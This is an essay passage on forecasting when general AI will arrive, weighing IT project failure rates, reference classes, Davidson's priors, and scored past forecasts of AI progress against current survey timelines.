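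According to Goedecke, the consultancy McKinsey claims that only one IT project in 200 finishes on time and on budget. In the large study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 60% of projects finished on or under budget. If both figures described the same projects, more than 99% of those within budget would have finished late. Goedecke's last figure, an 84% failure rate for "IT transformations" from a Forbes interview, comes without a definition of failure, and he later gives it as 81%.

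Standish's and NANDA's definitions of success can give opposite results for the same project, though he considers them close enough for a comparison. A tool that arrives a year late but doubles a team's output fails Standish's test and passes NANDA's. If the tool instead arrives on time and its users are happy but the benefits are modest, it passes Standish's test and fails NANDA's.

His conclusion may still be roughly right. If 25% of organisations with an AI pilot had a success, 75% didn't, which is close to Standish's 71% for ordinary projects in 2015. The match could easily be a coincidence, since NANDA counted organisations and Standish counted projects. We can conclude at most that the evidence gives no good reason to think AI projects fail much more often than other IT projects.

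Goedecke makes a better argument that some of the projects NANDA counted as failures may have been unfinished. He puts the average length of an IT project at 2.4 years in private companies and 3.9 years in the public sector. GPT-4, which he considers the first useful model, came out in March 2023, and NANDA finished its research in June 2025, about 2.25 years later. Even a company that started on the day GPT-4 came out would have had less time than an average private project takes.

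### Building a model and using one

Companies that adopt AI try to fit existing models into their work, while companies that build AI try to create models with abilities that no earlier model had. Creating general AI would be an achievement in building AI, even if no business ever used it.

*The GenAI Divide* describes a law firm that paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool. One of the firm's lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafts because the tool's summaries were rigid, although the vendor claimed that both used the same underlying technology. If so, the project disappointed even though the model worked, and the firm's experience gives no reason to think that OpenAI would fail to train a better model.

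Projects can also fail before the model matters much. For Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail*, three researchers spent four years with software developers at a multinational fashion company. They traced the company's troubles with AI projects to early dealings between the developers and other staff.

S&P Global's two surveys are another reason to treat adopting AI separately from building it. The share of companies dropping most of their AI trials more than doubled between late 2023 and late 2024, even though models were improving. Goedecke dates the first cheap, useful and reliable model to May 2024. Using the failure rate to measure progress towards general AI would have wrongly suggested that the technology was getting worse.

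Some failures do reveal limits of the models. Users told Challapally and colleagues that tools forgot their corrections and repeated the same mistakes, and concerns about output quality were the second most common barrier in their survey. This makes it odd that they ruled out model quality as an explanation for the 95%. But giving current models the work and grading it is a faster and more direct way to learn what models can't do than studying complaints from early 2025. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes such a test, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced.

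Goedecke points out that the enormous spending on AI depends on language models turning out to be transformative. If customers gave up on AI, investors might stop paying for ever larger training runs, which could slow work on general AI. But the failure rates aren't good evidence that customers are giving up, because a company can drop half its trials and spend more than before on the rest. Zava cites an April 2026 estimate by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, that 29% of the Fortune 500 were paying customers of a leading AI startup. This is evidence that large companies were buying AI products, whether or not their projects succeeded.

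### What if the test is economic?

Some people would say that general AI has arrived only when it changes the economy, which depends heavily on companies adopting it. A lab might finish a model in 2030 that could do any office job, and companies might then take ten years to reorganise around it. Someone who defines general AI by its abilities would date it to 2030, while someone waiting for a large effect on economic output might say 2040. Failed company projects could help estimate that ten-year delay, but they help little in predicting when the lab will finish.

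Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect a delay of this kind. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of change in society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think this delay could be shortened, and want research on how to make testing faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in some fields people take decades to put an invention to wide use.

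Opponents expect a sufficiently capable AI to remove such obstacles, and they have a point about some of those in the surveys. General AI could learn a client's preferences and remember last week's corrections, as a new employee does, so many of the complaints NANDA collected would disappear. But 28% of respondents to S&P Global's survey reported resistance from staff and 27% from customers, and a more capable model might worry staff more. It also couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

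The failure rates also make adoption look slower than it is, because companies can try again. If each pilot had a 25% chance of success, a company that ran five would have a 76% chance of at least one success, provided that the outcomes were independent. Employees may also start using AI without waiting for a pilot. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but people at more than 90% of the companies regularly used their own AI tools for work.

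## Which past cases should a forecaster use, and what do they imply for dates?

If company pilots are a poor guide to when a lab will finish general AI, a forecaster needs another set of past cases, and different sets give very different answers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a set the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers, marathon runners and 50-year-old men in general have different survival rates. Each rate is correct for its group, but the insurer needs a single number for this man.

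The logician John Venn discussed the reference class problem in the 19th century. Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which doesn't help much if the class that fits best, such as smokers who run marathons, has only a handful of records. Alan Hájek has argued that any account of probability that is useful for making decisions faces some version of the problem. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. General AI is an individual case, and the narrowest class, successful attempts to build it, is empty, so a forecaster has to use a broader class and argue for it.

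### Is general AI too new to compare with anything?

Managers often claim that their project is unlike any other, and it is a bad sign when they do. An AI company could make the same claim about general AI, arguing that no past record applies because nobody has built anything like it. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness Trap*, asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. On average, each extra point went with 5 percentage points more cost overrun. Of the projects rated 10, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

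The researchers then compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others in a larger database. All 59 had a precedent in the same organisation or industry. One manager gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who believe this don't learn from other projects. The causation could partly run the other way, if managers were more inclined to call a project unique when it was going badly. Either way, a forecaster who hears "this has never been done before" should expect a larger overrun.

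But the study can't show that new kinds of technology don't exist. It sampled ordinary company IT projects, such as a bank's work to comply with a regulation that applied to every bank in the area. Finding precedents for all of those projects is weak evidence that general AI has one.

*The Uniqueness Trap* also describes two cases that are closer to general AI. In one, somebody at a conference who had worked on mobile texting called it truly unique, and others pointed to the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. The history of those technologies would have suggested that texting would spread slowly at first and then quickly. Such histories help predict how people will take up an invention that already works, but not when somebody will invent something new.

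In the other case, from 2004, a Swedish official needed to know what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear plants and store the waste. No country had carried out such a programme, and Flyvbjerg thought he couldn't help. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, and raising the estimate as Sweden learned more. This was sensible, but the floor was probably very low. In Flyvbjerg's more recent comparison of project types, the average overrun for nuclear waste storage was about six times that for rail. A forecaster could likewise use IT project overruns as a floor for general AI, but the true overrun might be several times higher.

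### Ambitious research goals

A forecaster could look at how long scientists have taken to reach other ambitious goals, rather than at IT projects. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that nobody had built general AI yet.

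In the simplest version, each year is a trial that might succeed. Before the first trial, the forecaster gives it a chance of 1 in N. Every failure makes the goal look harder, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in N + n. For the next m years together, this works out as

chance of success = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without general AI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. If N is 300, the chance of general AI by then is 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%.

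Davidson chose N by looking at four reference classes. In the table, the last column applies the formula to each.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 8.9% |
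| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thought them the least relevant. He thought the top row the most relevant, and for it the report lists 11 successful efforts with a median time of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031. That date is too optimistic because a list of successes omits goals that researchers are still pursuing or have abandoned. The conservative estimate of 1/300 is meant to allow for these omissions.

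Davidson also tried measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so these versions had more trials before 2036 and gave higher chances of general AI by then. Averaging over the versions gave about an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an introduction to Davidson's report, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. The reply was that Davidson had relaxed the assumption of separate trials and the results had changed little, because they mostly depend on the first-year chance. That answers the complaint about trials, but the first-year chance is very uncertain. Davidson thought people could reasonably choose a value three times higher or lower.

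The method also ignores how much AI has improved. Redoing the simplest calculation at the end of 2026, with 70 failed years and 10 to go, gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%. In those six years AI went from GPT-3 to systems that write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, yet the forecast fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, because the formula counts only the years without general AI. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, which is now plentiful.

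### Earlier predictions of general AI

Past forecasts of general AI are a reference class too. Muehlhauser (2016), also written for Open Philanthropy, went back to the original sources for many of them. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over scientific research in an "explosive development" in 1978. By 1970, he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his estimate had moved 16 years later. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation".

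Some famous examples of failed AI forecasts are less damning than they look. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Most expected it by 2022 and were wrong, but the largest group expected it later and could still be right.

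Past forecasts aren't enough to conclude that people always predict general AI too early, because no forecast can be proved too late until general AI exists. If it arrives in 2035, Good's guess of 1978 will have been 57 years too early and a guess of 2100 will have been 65 years too late, but today we can only tell that the first was wrong. The forecasts also aren't independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of those in one well-known collection came from early AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists, or people questioned by a single interviewer.

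### "On the outside view"

Someone who says that general AI is unlikely soon "on the outside view" might have any of these classes in mind, or none. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people used the phrase for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the others benefited undeservedly from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He named Davidson's four classes as an example of actual reference class forecasting, and wanted people to drop the phrase and say which method they were using.

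Kokotajlo also quoted someone who thought people had to rely on the outside view because nobody had ever seen general AI take off. He replied that this reasoning was backwards, since the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

One reviewer thought a permanent ban on the phrase went too far, because people misuse plenty of useful words, and suggested asking what someone means by it instead. Kokotajlo called this advice sensible but stood by his own. Both would ask the same of a sceptic who cites software failures. Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may have only a few cases and weaker similarities. The IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data are a proper reference class for a bank's new payments system, but they are closer to an analogy for general AI.

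### What an overrun does to a date

Even so, it is worth working out what the software record would imply if it did apply. Suppose a company starts in January 2027 with a plan to build general AI in five years. The typical public-sector IT project in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data finished 24% late, and the worst sixth of projects in their 2011 sample took almost 70% longer than planned:

5 years × 1.24 = 6.2 years

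5 years × 1.70 = 8.5 years

The finish date moves from January 2032 to early 2033 in one case and to mid-2035 in the other. With an overrun of 117%, the rough figure for GPT-5, the project would finish in late 2037. These delays matter to investors and governments, but the company still succeeds in every case.

The delay also depends on the length of the plan. A lab that expects to finish in two years would be about six months late with a 24% overrun and about 17 months late with a 70% overrun. Typical software delays are therefore not enough reason to call a lab's two-year plan absurd.

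### What if most attempts fail?

Cancellation is a bigger threat than delay, but several companies are trying to build general AI and only one has to succeed. Suppose each attempt fails two times in three, as Jones reported for the largest software projects. If five companies try and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 1 − 32/243 ≈ 87%

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because the leading labs train similar networks on similar text, and many buy chips from the same supplier. If general AI needs an idea that nobody has had, all five could fail together.

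Let q be the chance of an obstacle that would stop everyone, and s the chance that a single attempt succeeds if there is no such obstacle. Then

chance of at least one success = (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − s)⁵)

To keep the comparison fair, the table adjusts s so that each attempt still fails two times in three overall.

| Chance of a shared obstacle (q) | Success per attempt without one (s) | At least one success in five |
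|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 37% | 81% |
| 20% | 42% | 75% |
| 33% | 50% | 65% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 67% | 100% | 33% |

In the bottom row, the five companies all succeed or all fail, so five are no better than one. Davidson initially gave a 10% to 20% chance that general AI is impossible, which corresponds to 81% or 75% in the table. For attempts within a particular decade, the chance of a shared obstacle should be higher, because a shortage of chips or a missing idea could stop everyone for years without making general AI impossible.

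Adding more companies doesn't help if they all face the same insurmountable obstacle. With q at 50%, even a thousand attempts would have at most a 50% chance of producing a success. A sceptic therefore has to argue mainly about q, but software statistics provide very little evidence about it, because the usual reasons for cancelling software, such as incomplete requirements, stop one project without affecting its competitors.

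### Have AI forecasts been too early or too late?

Many of the AI progress predictions that researchers have scored gave dates that were too late. This is a reason not to push back every predicted date for AI, even though software estimates tend to be too early.

In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI scores on two difficult tests. The contestants were professional superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress, and forecasters underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

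A larger tournament in 2022 had the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

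The participants expected AI progress too late but carbon capture too early, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The lower of the two groups' median forecasts was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The four AI questions are also a small sample, because they were related and one surprise about language models could have spoiled all four forecasts.

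Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who expected much faster progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
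| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about fixing software faults, but about right or too cautious on the other tests. Revenue was almost double what they expected, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than nearly anyone else.

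Some forecasts have been too early. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their later review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been 58% to 66% as fast as in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's speed, everything takes 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as long, a schedule overrun of 54%. That is between the 24% and 70% in the example above and would move the events of 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. However, the AI Futures Project also reported that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

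Company leaders have also predicted dates that were too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) checks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked predictions can't establish a failure rate, and some misses were closer than others. For example, one of the failed predictions was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic's leadership said the share at its own company was above 90%, counting scripts and experiments.

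Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, a schedule overrun of 0% to 200%.

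The leaders' predictions have tended to be too early, much like software estimates, while outsiders' predictions have mostly been too late. One reason may be that the two groups predict different things. A leader is usually describing the company's own plans, but a forecaster who predicts a test score is estimating when any company will reach it. If five labs would take three, four, five, six and seven years to reach some milestone, the average is five years, but the first lab gets there in three. The date of general AI depends on the fastest project, while overrun statistics cover all the projects that finish.

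None of this directly tests forecasts of general AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. A person could predict AI test scores perfectly and still be wrong by decades about when general AI will arrive, if high scores turn out to mean less than they seem to.

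### The dates forecasters give now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined general AI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters expected it in 2047.

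Those dates assume that general AI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Part of the 69-year gap could be the time needed to put the machines to work, but question wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give dates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect general AI within one to four years.

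Kokotajlo expects AI to reach an important step before then, when a leading company would rather keep the AI than all its human programmers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group's next update made its timelines slightly shorter again. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

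The panel that gave 2050 also forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.
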